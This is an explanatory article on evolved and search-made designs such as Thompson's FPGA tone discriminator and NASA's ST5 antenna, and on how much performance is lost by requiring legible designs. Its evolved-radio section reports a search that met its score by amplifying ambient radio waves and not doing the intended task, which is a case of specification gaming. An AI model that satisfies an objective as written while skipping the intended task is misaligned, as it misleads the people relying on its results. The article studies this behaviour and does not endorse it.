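# Machine-made designs that beat human ones but resist understanding

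## What makes a design illegible and how its advantage is measured

Computer programs now make some of the engineering designs that people used to make by hand. Such a program tries many candidates, measures how well each works and builds on the best. Since the 1990s, these programs have produced circuits, antennas, chess evaluations, computer code and network controllers that beat human designs in the comparisons their makers ran. In many cases, nobody could fully explain why the design worked. Engineers rely on understanding to repair a design, adapt it and know when it will fail, so it matters how much performance they would give up by accepting only designs they understand.

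### Search, learning and the objective

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* describes how Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues used a program to improve chocolate chip cookies at Google's offices in Pittsburgh and California. The program proposed amounts of sugar, butter, salt and other ingredients, cooks baked the recipe, and volunteers scored the result. The program then used all the scores so far to fit a statistical model of how taste depends on ingredients, and proposed new recipes where the model predicted the largest expected improvement. The team repeated this process for 144 experiments.

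Search is an automatic procedure that proposes candidates, scores them and builds on the best. The objective is the score the search is meant to raise, which for the cookies was the tasters' average rating. In evolutionary search, which copies and mutates the better candidates, the objective is usually called fitness. Learning means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its output fits the data or earns a higher score. The cookie program learned a model of taste and used it to guide the search. In other cases, the learned model is the finished design.

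The objective did not reward recipes for being easy to explain. The program's model of Pittsburgh tastes eventually favoured a quarter teaspoon of cayenne pepper and some orange extract. Anyone can read that recipe, but a baker cannot learn from it what the orange extract does or whether it would still help with a different chocolate.

A design is legible if a competent engineer can say what each part is for and predict what happens when a part or a condition changes. An illegible design works, but nobody can explain it in this way. Many designs fall in between, where engineers can explain only some of the parts and predict behavior under only some conditions.

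### Three sources of illegibility

Some designs have parts that an engineer can read but that are there only because they improved the score. A search may bend an antenna wire at an odd angle, or put a strange instruction into a program, because candidates with that feature scored better than those without it. The engineer can measure the bend and look up the instruction but can't name a purpose for either, so it is hard to tell which changes would stop the design from working.

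In other designs, the function is spread over parts that don't form modules. Neural networks, for example, compute through many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and a single weight rarely has a separate function. The same can be true of circuits. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) ran an evolutionary search on a simulated network of 100 logic gates, each of which took between one and five billionths of a second to respond. The goal was a regular signal of 1,000 cycles a second. After 40 generations the best circuit produced about 4,000, which missed the target but was some 4,500 times slower than the best random circuit at the start. The researchers found that pulse trains of slightly different frequencies interfered with each other and produced a slow beat. But this happened throughout the network, and an automatic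 procedure that looked for self-contained groups of gates found none, so the principle explains the circuit as a whole but reveals very little about what any one of its 68 connected gates does.

The same circuit also depended on gate delays, a physical effect that the engineer's usual model leaves out. Each simulated gate had its own fixed delay, and when Thompson and colleagues assigned new random delays within the same range, the circuit performed no better than a randomly generated one. Digital designers normally treat gates as ideal switches and make sure that small differences in delay do not matter, so they could not have predicted this failure from their usual model. Thompson and colleagues expected evolution on real hardware to exploit many more such effects, including stray capacitance and interference between wires, and Thompson's evolved circuit on a physical chip soon confirmed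 this.

Distinguishing these sources is useful because they call for different remedies. Later study may explain an odd part, and a more detailed physical model may reveal an effect that a simpler one left out. Where the function has no boundaries, it is less clear where an engineer should begin.

### How people keep designs understandable

Human designers avoid most of this trouble by splitting a system into parts, limiting how the parts can affect each other, and building larger units out of smaller ones that already work.

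In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why this helps. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each split by thin partitions into cubicles. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within a unit and only weakly, in aggregate, between units. He warned that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding."

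Layers also make a system easier to build. Simon compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One works in stable subassemblies of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon also applied the argument to biological evolution, which gives some reason to expect that automatic search will sometimes produce modules on its own. Thompson and colleagues accept that modules may help evolution, but they suspect evolved modules could look very different from the ones engineers design.

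Designers of digital electronics think of a transistor as a switch that is either on or off. A real transistor passes through intermediate states, and the designer has to stop those states from influencing the result, typically with a global clock that makes each part of the circuit wait until its neighbours have settled. This restriction rules out every circuit that would do something useful in the intermediate states. Thompson and colleagues argued that evolution doesn't need such restrictions, because it tests the real behaviour of each variation and so doesn't need the simplified model.

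Software can also trade performance for ease of understanding. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of splitting up a small indexing program. One made each processing step a module, so changing how the program stored its text meant changing every module. The other hid each such decision inside a single module, where a programmer could study or alter it separately. Parnas warned that the second version would usually run less efficiently if programmers built it in the ordinary way, because its modules must keep calling one another. In a course on fast software, Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, describes performance as a currency with which programmers "buy" properties such as clarity and modularity.

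Parnas also saw a way to avoid the loss of speed. People could write separate modules, and a tool could merge them into the program that runs. The running program might have no clear modules, but nobody would need to read it. With such a tool, keeping a design legible may slow the program very little.

Physical products offer less room for this because people take apart the same object that has to perform. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, point out that interfaces between modules take up space and add weight, while a less modular product can use one part for several functions. They cite Boeing's concept for an aircraft whose wing and body merge into one shape, which was projected to burn 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional design. They also took apart two pairs of products and scored each product on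 an index where values near 1 mean highly modular. A desk phone scored 0.87 and a mobile phone 0.78; a desktop computer scored 0.87 and a laptop 0.84. Two pairs are weak evidence, and the difference between the computers is small. People designed all four products, so makers can still understand a tightly integrated design.

### The reported gap and the price of legibility

Published results usually report the gap between a machine's design and a human baseline, which is the performance of the machine's design minus that of the human design it competes against. Readers can easily mistake this gap for the performance lost by requiring a design to be legible, which is the performance of the best design of any kind minus that of the best legible design.

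Suppose a human design scores 100 and a machine's design scores 120, so the reported gap is 20. An engineer then studies the machine's design, works out some of what makes it good, and writes a legible design that scores 115. Compared with the best design now known, requiring legibility loses at most 5 points, and less if someone writes a better legible design. The loss would grow again if a machine found a design that scored 130. A legible design could always have gained the other 15 points, but no human had written one that did. Those points still count in favour of using search, since the engineer needed the machine's design to find them.

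The idea of a price has a precedent in machine learning, where Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, proposed a formal way to state how much predictive accuracy a more interpretable model gives up. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put the matter more generally. Let H be the set of all models a learning procedure may choose from, and H_I the subset that people judge interpretable. If R* stands for the lowest error rate that any model in a set can reach, then

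R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I),

because every model in H_I is also in H. The price of legibility therefore cannot be negative.

When training data are scarce, a procedure that searches a larger set of models has more room to fit accidents in the data. Dziugaite and colleagues show that a procedure restricted to legible models may then find the more accurate one. With plentiful data that advantage fades, and any real difference between the two sets shows up in the results. So a study may report no gap, or one in favour of the legible design, even when the best legible model is less accurate than the best model in the larger set.

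Work on language models offers a rough parallel to the example of 100, 120 and 115. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a form that a weaker model could check. It reached 60% accuracy, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct, and they called this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and used a second to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The first model got 57.0% right, and accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%. A single model trained for both jobs at once got 22.3%. On these figures, most of the tax came from training one model to do both jobs. However, the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten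 solutions easier to follow. A solution can also be checkable by a weaker model without explaining what each part is for.

### Four distortions in the comparison

A weak baseline can exaggerate a design's advantage. The cookie tasters in Pittsburgh at first compared the program's recipes with a packaged supermarket cookie. Once the new cookies were regularly winning, Kochanski and colleagues switched to a control that they baked fresh alongside the others. Engineering baselines can vary far more. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, Leiserson and colleagues sped up a simple Python program for multiplying two large matrices by a factor of roughly 60,000, from about six hours to under half a second. A machine-made program a thousand times faster than the Python version would still have been about 60 times slower than theirs. In *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC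 Methodology*, Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer wrote that good chips from automated design tools were two to five times slower than handcrafted ones, so the choice of baseline could also decide the result in chip design.

**Unequal search effort.** The bakers on the cookie project scooped more than a hundred thousand cookies, and a cookbook author with the same tasters and as many rounds might have found some of the same improvements. Equal computing time does not always make a contest fair, because legible designs can be harder to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one method for producing sparser, more readable decision trees took up to a hundred times as long as the ordinary method. Dziugaite and colleagues give a theoretical example, a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. On a standard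 assumption in complexity theory, no fast procedure can reliably learn such a rule in that short form. A fast procedure exists if the rule may instead be written as a long list of three-way alternatives, with up to 64,000 entries for only 20 variables.

**Narrow tests.** For the same amount of flour, the program's model favoured 262 grams of sugar in Pittsburgh and 90 grams in California, where it also removed almost all the cayenne. The tasters, setting and baking procedure differed between the two sites, and Kochanski and colleagues could not say which was responsible. If they had tested only in Pittsburgh, they would have had a winning recipe and no sign that it might not win elsewhere.

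**A design can improve on one measure and get worse on another.** The tasters disagreed about cayenne, and an average score hid the disagreement. Low-butter dough was noticeably harder for the bakery staff to scoop, but the objective didn't include their effort. The same can happen when an engineer merges parts to save weight. Hölttä and colleagues list easier upgrades and independent work on each module among the benefits of keeping parts separate, and a comparison on weight alone would miss both.

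Researchers draw three conclusions from the record of machine-made designs. Some hold that requiring legibility sacrifices a lot of performance, because the restrictions that keep designs understandable also exclude the best ones. This view is close to the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Others hold that most of the reported gap disappears when comparisons use strong baselines and equal effort, which would leave legible designs at or near the top. A third group holds that engineers can often avoid giving up performance, because they can test or prove that a design works without understanding how.

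## Evolved circuits and the case for unconstrained search

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex made the classic argument that design rules made for human minds leave some of hardware's capabilities unused. He then tested it on a real chip.

### Thompson's argument

In a 1995 paper on robot controllers, Thompson wrote that the space of circuits open to evolution is "far larger" than the space in which a human designer works. Thompson's explanation, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, is that nobody can design a circuit from its full physics. An engineer would have to keep in view, at every stage, linked equations for the electrical and electromagnetic behaviour of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. In Thompson's view, designers use modules and clocks to make that calculation manageable, and a search that tests its circuits on a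 real chip can do without them.

Thompson and colleagues first tried this on a wheeled robot that had to keep away from the walls of an empty arena. A conventional controller would use a timer to measure each sonar echo, a central unit that steps from state to state in time with a clock, and a pulse generator for each motor. They removed the timers and pulse generators, connected the sonars and motors directly to a small logic circuit, and let the search choose the clock's speed and which signals had to wait for it. The resulting controller steered the robot with 32 bits of memory and a few one-bit stores.

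In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) reported evolving the robot's controller both with and without the orthodox constraints. Only the unconstrained search used the hardware's extra capabilities. This is close to a direct test of what designers lose by imposing a rule, because the architecture stayed the same and only the rule changed. But avoiding walls in an empty room is a simple task, so the result is weak evidence about larger circuits.

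### The tone discriminator

Thompson's best-known experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells that can each perform a simple logic function. Bits in the chip's memory set each cell's function and connections, so loading new bits turns the chip into a different circuit. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any setting.

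The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave (1,000 cycles a second) from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson granted that this would be trivially easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but the circuit had neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while the waves repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds. The 100 cells therefore had to respond to time differences about 100,000 times longer than their own delays. According to Thompson, many people thought it could not be done.

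A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described each candidate. The search started with 50 random strings. To make each new generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. The program spliced two parents together at a random point with a probability of 0.7, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each of the 49 strings.

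To score a candidate, the program loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If A₁ is the average reading for the five 1 kHz tones and A₁₀ the average for the five 10 kHz tones, the score was

fitness = | k₁A₁ − k₂A₁₀ |,

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. Thompson measured these constants so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. When both constants were 1, slight differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave such circuits a small positive score, and the search could not get away from them. A copied square wave is high for half the time and contributes about 1, so a perfect circuit, with a steady high output for one tone and a steady low output for the other, scores about 2.

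The form of the score also mattered. In earlier attempts, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and these failed. With the integrator, even very small improvements raised the score, so the search could accumulate them.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input, with a fast ripple on the high part of the wave. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms. The search gradually improved on this, and Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The gates were no longer acting as logic gates,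 and the transistors were passing through intermediate voltages that digital design rules are meant to keep from affecting the result.

At generation 2,800 the only remaining fault was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. The output had also flipped and was now low for the 1 kHz tone. This did not affect the score, which measured only the size of the difference between the outputs for the two tones. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took the best circuit at that point as the result. By then the program had run 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, over two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

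### Unconnected cells and a narrow temperature range

The finished circuit had many feedback paths and no obvious modules. Thompson first removed every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half of them. A program then fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one at a time, and kept each change that did not lower the score. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He found that only 32 cells had to remain active.

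Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer reading only the wiring diagram would have deleted them. Holding one of them constant, in the top left corner, caused occasional stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to the logic function of another, in the bottom right, severely damaged the circuit's behaviour, even though no other cell used that function's result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

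The circuit gave correct answers well beyond the two tones used in the search. Its output held steady at 5 volts for every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Temperature shifted these limits. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10°C range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. In each case, the output for one of the two tones flickered a small fraction of the time.

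To test whether the circuits depended on particular cells, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original region, its fittest circuit again lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

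The circuit depended on temperature and on the manufacturing peculiarities of its chip, but Thompson's measurements show a gradual loss of performance when these changed. On a second chip of the same type, it worked less well than on the original. A product would need wider tolerances. Later retellings make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, states that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of one chip.

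### What the 1999 analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, tried to find out how the circuit measured time. They drew the active cells as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts. Whenever the input was high, the gates in the first two parts blocked their own feedback loops, and all of them settled to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. The third part was a small loop that held the output steady. The output could change only after the input fell.

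Each pulse, the high part of a wave, lasts 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Puzzlingly, nothing in the circuit appeared to change during that time, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, the output had taken the correct value for the pulse's length.

Thompson and Layzell checked this by measuring power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time and saw no activity. In case some pulses were too short to survive that route, they built a detector on the chip, and it registered nothing. Finally, they simulated the circuit with many delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate chips with similar relative delays. Neither the simulations nor the rebuilt circuit worked.

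They then went back through the saved results of the search to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had an identical logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits differed in details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

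Some physical property of the chip must therefore have stored the length of the pulse. Thompson and Layzell ruled out beat frequencies, self-heating and several other candidates but did not identify the property. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, later described it as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge between nearby parts of the chip.

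The analysis explained most of what happened next. The stored difference altered the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation in the first part of the circuit, and the other two parts converted that into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this conversion, which depended on the exact signal delays between the parts, in simulation. The unconnected cells all lay on or beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation caused the same kind of errors as holding those cells fixed on the chip.

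Thompson and Layzell argued that nobody may ever be able to say what each part of some evolved circuits is for, but that an engineer can still answer a precise question about whether such a circuit is fit for use. They were particularly concerned about circuits that run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, since a fitness test lasting a few seconds would never reveal this. In the tone discriminator, each high half of the input wave reset all the gates to the same fixed state, so a problem was very unlikely to build up slowly in the logic, whatever the timing effect turned out to be.

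That result is useful even though the explanation is partial, but it covers only one of the two risks they named. The other was that heat, electrical noise or ageing would gradually change the components. The reset does not protect against this, and nobody can calculate how ten years of use would alter the stored property until it is identified.

### How efficient the circuit was

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but added that "such assertions are always open to attack from genius designers". Nobody had built a human design under the same limits for comparison, so the experiment reported no difference in silicon use between the two. The 32-cell circuit is striking mainly because people expected the task to be impossible.

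An engineer could conceivably design a circuit for this task. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes a hand-made oscillator on a newer FPGA, with 96 cells that pass a signal round a loop without a clock. It ran at about 9.5 million cycles a second. At that rate, a 50-microsecond pulse lasts about 475 cycles and a 500-microsecond pulse about 4,750, so a counter that reaches roughly a thousand could tell them apart. Such a counter needs about ten stages, each of which halves the frequency. A shorter loop would leave room for the counter but would run faster, so the counter would need more stages. An engineer could explain every part of this circuit, but testing Thompson's claim requires knowing whether it would fit in 100 cells, or in 32.

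Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum concluded that conventional methods leave most possible circuits unexplored and that evolution can reach some of these. Their third hypothesis was that evolution can in practice produce unconventional designs that are in some sense better, but they called it only "a good working one".

A later experiment bears on whether human building blocks hold a search back. In *On the Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using Building Blocks*, Langeheine, Trefzer and colleagues used a chip at the University of Heidelberg with 256 programmable transistors to evolve circuits that distinguished 40 kHz from 200 kHz. In one set of runs, the search arranged individual transistors freely, while in the other it had to build with four standard logic gates, though it could still adjust the sizes of their transistors. The best circuits from the two sets did not differ significantly.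 The runs with standard gates reached moderate quality more often, while many of the runs with individual transistors got stuck on a constant output of 2.5 volts, halfway between the two target voltages.

In this case, a human constraint made the search more reliable without making its best result noticeably worse. But the free search was limited to a smaller area of the chip to keep the number of possible designs comparable. Both sets of circuits were worse than Thompson's, though Langeheine and colleagues pointed out that the experiments differed in many ways, including the greater resources of Thompson's FPGA. Even a circuit made of familiar gates can be impossible to understand, because the search may connect them in ways nobody can follow.

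### The evolved radio

An FPGA is hard to analyse because test equipment can reach only a small part of it. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a test board built partly to solve this problem. Its programmable switches connect plug-in components, so a search can rewire them and a researcher can probe the connections.

Bird and Layzell describe a search on this board for a 25,000-cycle-per-second oscillator made from ten transistors. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but the search had no capacitors. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell also gave credit for the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. Of 20 runs, 10 produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

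Some of the other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal of rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected to the transistors through an open switch with very high resistance. The output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the circuit.

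The radio is good evidence for Thompson's claim that a search on real hardware can use effects that no designer put into a model. It does little to show that this leads to better products, because the circuit scored well without doing the intended job. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning and describes the same problem, in which a system can meet its objective as written without doing the intended task.

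The successful oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but worked again once reloaded, whether the iron was on or off. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because current flowed to ground through it, as a simulation confirmed. But a simulation of the oscillators with all the expected stray capacitance failed to oscillate, and Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how the circuits worked.

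Bird and Layzell wrote that constraints on the search would make its circuits "more transparent" but would also sacrifice any advantages that unconventional designs might have. They had shown that such designs exist, but they had not measured the advantages.

### Replications on modern chips

Research of this kind nearly stopped soon after Thompson's experiment. Whitley and colleagues blame Xilinx's decision to discontinue the XC6200 chip series, for which it had published the exact meaning of the configuration bits. Manufacturers encrypted or withheld this information for later chips, so researchers could no longer let a search edit the bits directly. Other accounts, which Whitley and colleagues dispute, put more weight on slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits.

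The work became possible again after programmers reverse-engineered the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used the chip to evolve an oscillator with a frequency of about 1,000 cycles a second. In 100 generations of 50 circuits, the best one reached the maximum score, but its frequency varied by as much as 100 cycles a second.

They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at about 30,000 cycles a second on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. The circuit worked normally again after the chip cooled. The hand-made oscillator, which an engineer could understand, also depended on the physical details of the chip, but its frequency varied only from 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles a second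 across four chips.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. The original result therefore did not depend on one unusual chip from the 1990s. Faster reconfiguration also makes such searches more practical, since Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds just to load each candidate.

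Evolved circuits of this kind are still small. *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) includes one among its test designs, which used 462 of the chip's 7,680 basic logic units. A complete but simple conventional computer used more than 5,000.

### Evolved hardware in 2026

Some researchers have taken Thompson's approach further from conventional electronics. *Evolution in Materio*, a survey of searches that use the physics of materials, describes how Harding and Miller evolved "circuits" in liquid crystal that filter analogue signals. For ordinary chips, however, most searches run in simulation because, according to Whitley and colleagues, manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. They still consider it wasteful to ignore the physical differences between chips, and point to a compromise from 2006 in which people designed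 the circuit and a search only adjusted the clock timing of the finished chips to correct for manufacturing errors.

Recent projects have mostly kept the search within rules that engineers already use. *SPECS* (2026) presents an evolutionary method for analogue circuits that changes both the components and the connections between them, with wiring constraints that keep every candidate electrically valid. The method outperformed other automatic methods on four design tasks. Those comparisons show that evolution can do well within the constraints, but not how much better a circuit outside them might be.

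Other searches work on text that engineers can read. *CktEvo* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to repeatedly revise a digital circuit's source code, which standard tools then turn into gates. Without human intervention, the system reduced the product of circuit area and signal delay by 10.5%. *GoalEvolve* (2026) instead applies evolution to the source code of the programs that lay out chips. Engineers can inspect the changes in both cases, but they may not be able to say why a change helped.

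*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) shares the older field's aim of hardware that adapts by itself, and cites both Thompson and Whitley. It trains a neural network to reconfigure a circuit's gates, so a single run of the network replaces the long search through a population. The network repaired more than 99.99% of errors, even when the damage was up to five times larger than any in its training. The resulting gates are ordinary logic gates, so engineers can still use formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a circuit meets its specification. This depends on keeping the gates digital, one of the constraints Thompson removed.

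## Antennas, radio chips and optical instruments designed by search

Thompson's tone discriminator depended on a property of its chip that no simulation reproduced. Other searches avoid this problem by scoring each candidate in a simulator built on well-tested equations, such as those for radio waves or laser light. By moving a wire or a mirror in the same simulator, an engineer can predict well what each change will do, even if nobody can say why the design has its particular shape.

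### NASA's evolved antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites, each about half a metre across and about 25 kilograms, to measure how solar activity affects the magnetic region around Earth. Each satellite had one antenna on top and another underneath.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the requirements for the orbit that NASA first planned, about 35,000 kilometres above Earth. At every angle between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, the signal had to be at least as strong as one from an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions, which is a gain of 0 dBic. The limit on the standing wave ratio, which measures how much power the antenna reflects back, was 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz (just under 1% of the power reflected) and 1.5 at the receiving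 frequency of 7,209 MHz (4% reflected). The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

The better known of the team's two searches represented each antenna as a tree of construction commands. The command "forward" adds a straight wire of a given length and radius, and three "rotate" commands turn the direction of the next wire about the x, y or z axis. The wire branches wherever the tree does. The program started from a feed wire 0.4 centimetres long, followed the commands to build one arm, and added three copies turned by 90°, 180° and 270°. The search kept a population of 200 trees, and a standard simulator calculated how each antenna would perform.

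The program multiplied three numbers to get a score, and lower scores were better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier.

- The vswr part is the product of the two standing wave ratios, with an extra penalty above 1.15 for transmitting and 1.25 for receiving. A ratio below 1.1 earned no further reward.
- The gain part is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall in gain, which the program checked every 5° against a target of 0.5 dBic. The real requirement was 0 dBic, so this left a margin for errors in the simulation.
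- The outlier part is 1 plus 0.1 for every checked direction in which the gain fell below about 0 dBic. An antenna with many slightly weak directions therefore scored badly even if its total shortfall was small.

Nobody can bend a wire to exactly the simulated angle, so the program simulated each antenna several times with small random errors in the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. Antennas from these runs also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

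The best antenna, ST5-3-10, had what Lohn and colleagues called an "unusual organic-looking structure" that an expert would probably not have produced. Its construction commands do not explain the shape, and they include sequences of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough. In a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the antenna met the gain requirement, but its standing wave ratios were slightly too high, which the team blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment.

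During this antenna's flight qualification, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the axis. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that an antenna with four identical arms sends no signal along its axis because of its symmetry, so ST5-3-10 could not be adapted. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to make precisely. They also gave each angle its own target and weight. They replaced the outlier part of the score with one that rewarded even coverage all the way round, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute.

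The new search produced an antenna called ST5-33-142-7, and the redesign took less than a month. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the requirements, and NASA launched it on 22 March 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The team had adapted the design without knowing what each bend was for. But they needed to understand antennas in general, because the simulator's results would not have led them to give up the four arms.

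### What the efficiency figures compare

NASA had also hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna with four wires wound round a common axis. Linden and colleagues mounted antennas in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices were 38% efficient, a helix with an evolved antenna was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. They do not define efficiency, but they link the evolved antennas' advantage to high gain over a wider range of angles, which reduces the power the satellite needs.

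The evolved antenna in these tests was probably not the one that flew. The plots published with the figures show a pair of helices, and a helix paired with an evolved antenna, ST5-104.33. ST5-104.33 is neither the flight antenna nor one of the two that the team built for the original orbit. The text does not name the antennas in the 93% pair.

The satellites seem to have carried one antenna of each kind. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) states that three copies of the evolved antenna flew on three satellites, each with two antennas. A bibliography entry for *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) notes that NASA also flew the traditional helix. The 80% figure is therefore the closest to the arrangement in orbit.

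The 2008 paper describes the two antennas evolved for the original orbit, one from each of the team's search methods, as only "comparable in performance" to the helix. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, a chapter the team wrote before the redesign, uses the same wording. This does not contradict the 93% figure, which comes from later tests. However, Hornby and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the same two early antennas "outperformed" the helix.

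The choice of word may depend on which target a reader has in mind. Besides its formal requirement, the mission had a "desired" pattern with a gain of 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°. The mission managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to this pattern, and the contractor tuned the helix for it. The helix did not strictly meet the formal requirement. The evolved antenna did, but the search had not targeted the desired pattern.

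The comparison of labour also concerns the first antenna, ST5-3-10. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing and building its first prototype took about three person-months, against five for the helix. The evolved antenna needed no phasing circuit, which saved some of the work. The 93%, the three person-months and the 2006 flight therefore probably refer to three different antennas.

These results show that a search could quickly meet a difficult specification. The gap between 38% and 93% is large, but it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring a design that people can understand. The only conventional antenna compared was the contractor's helix, which was designed to produce a different radiation pattern for an orbit that NASA later abandoned. Nobody reports asking an engineer to design the best understandable antenna for the new orbit.

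For a NASA relay satellite, the same team, Linden and colleagues, limited the search to a familiar design, the crossed Yagi antenna, in which a row of metal crosses focuses the signal in one direction. The search could change only the number, size and spacing of the crosses. After about 150 initial runs of up to 50,000 simulations each, and two further rounds of refinement, one design exceeded the specification and could replace the two separate types of antenna that the mission had asked for. Engineers know what the crosses in such an antenna do, even if they cannot say why the search arrived at these exact sizes.

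### Radio chips made of pixels

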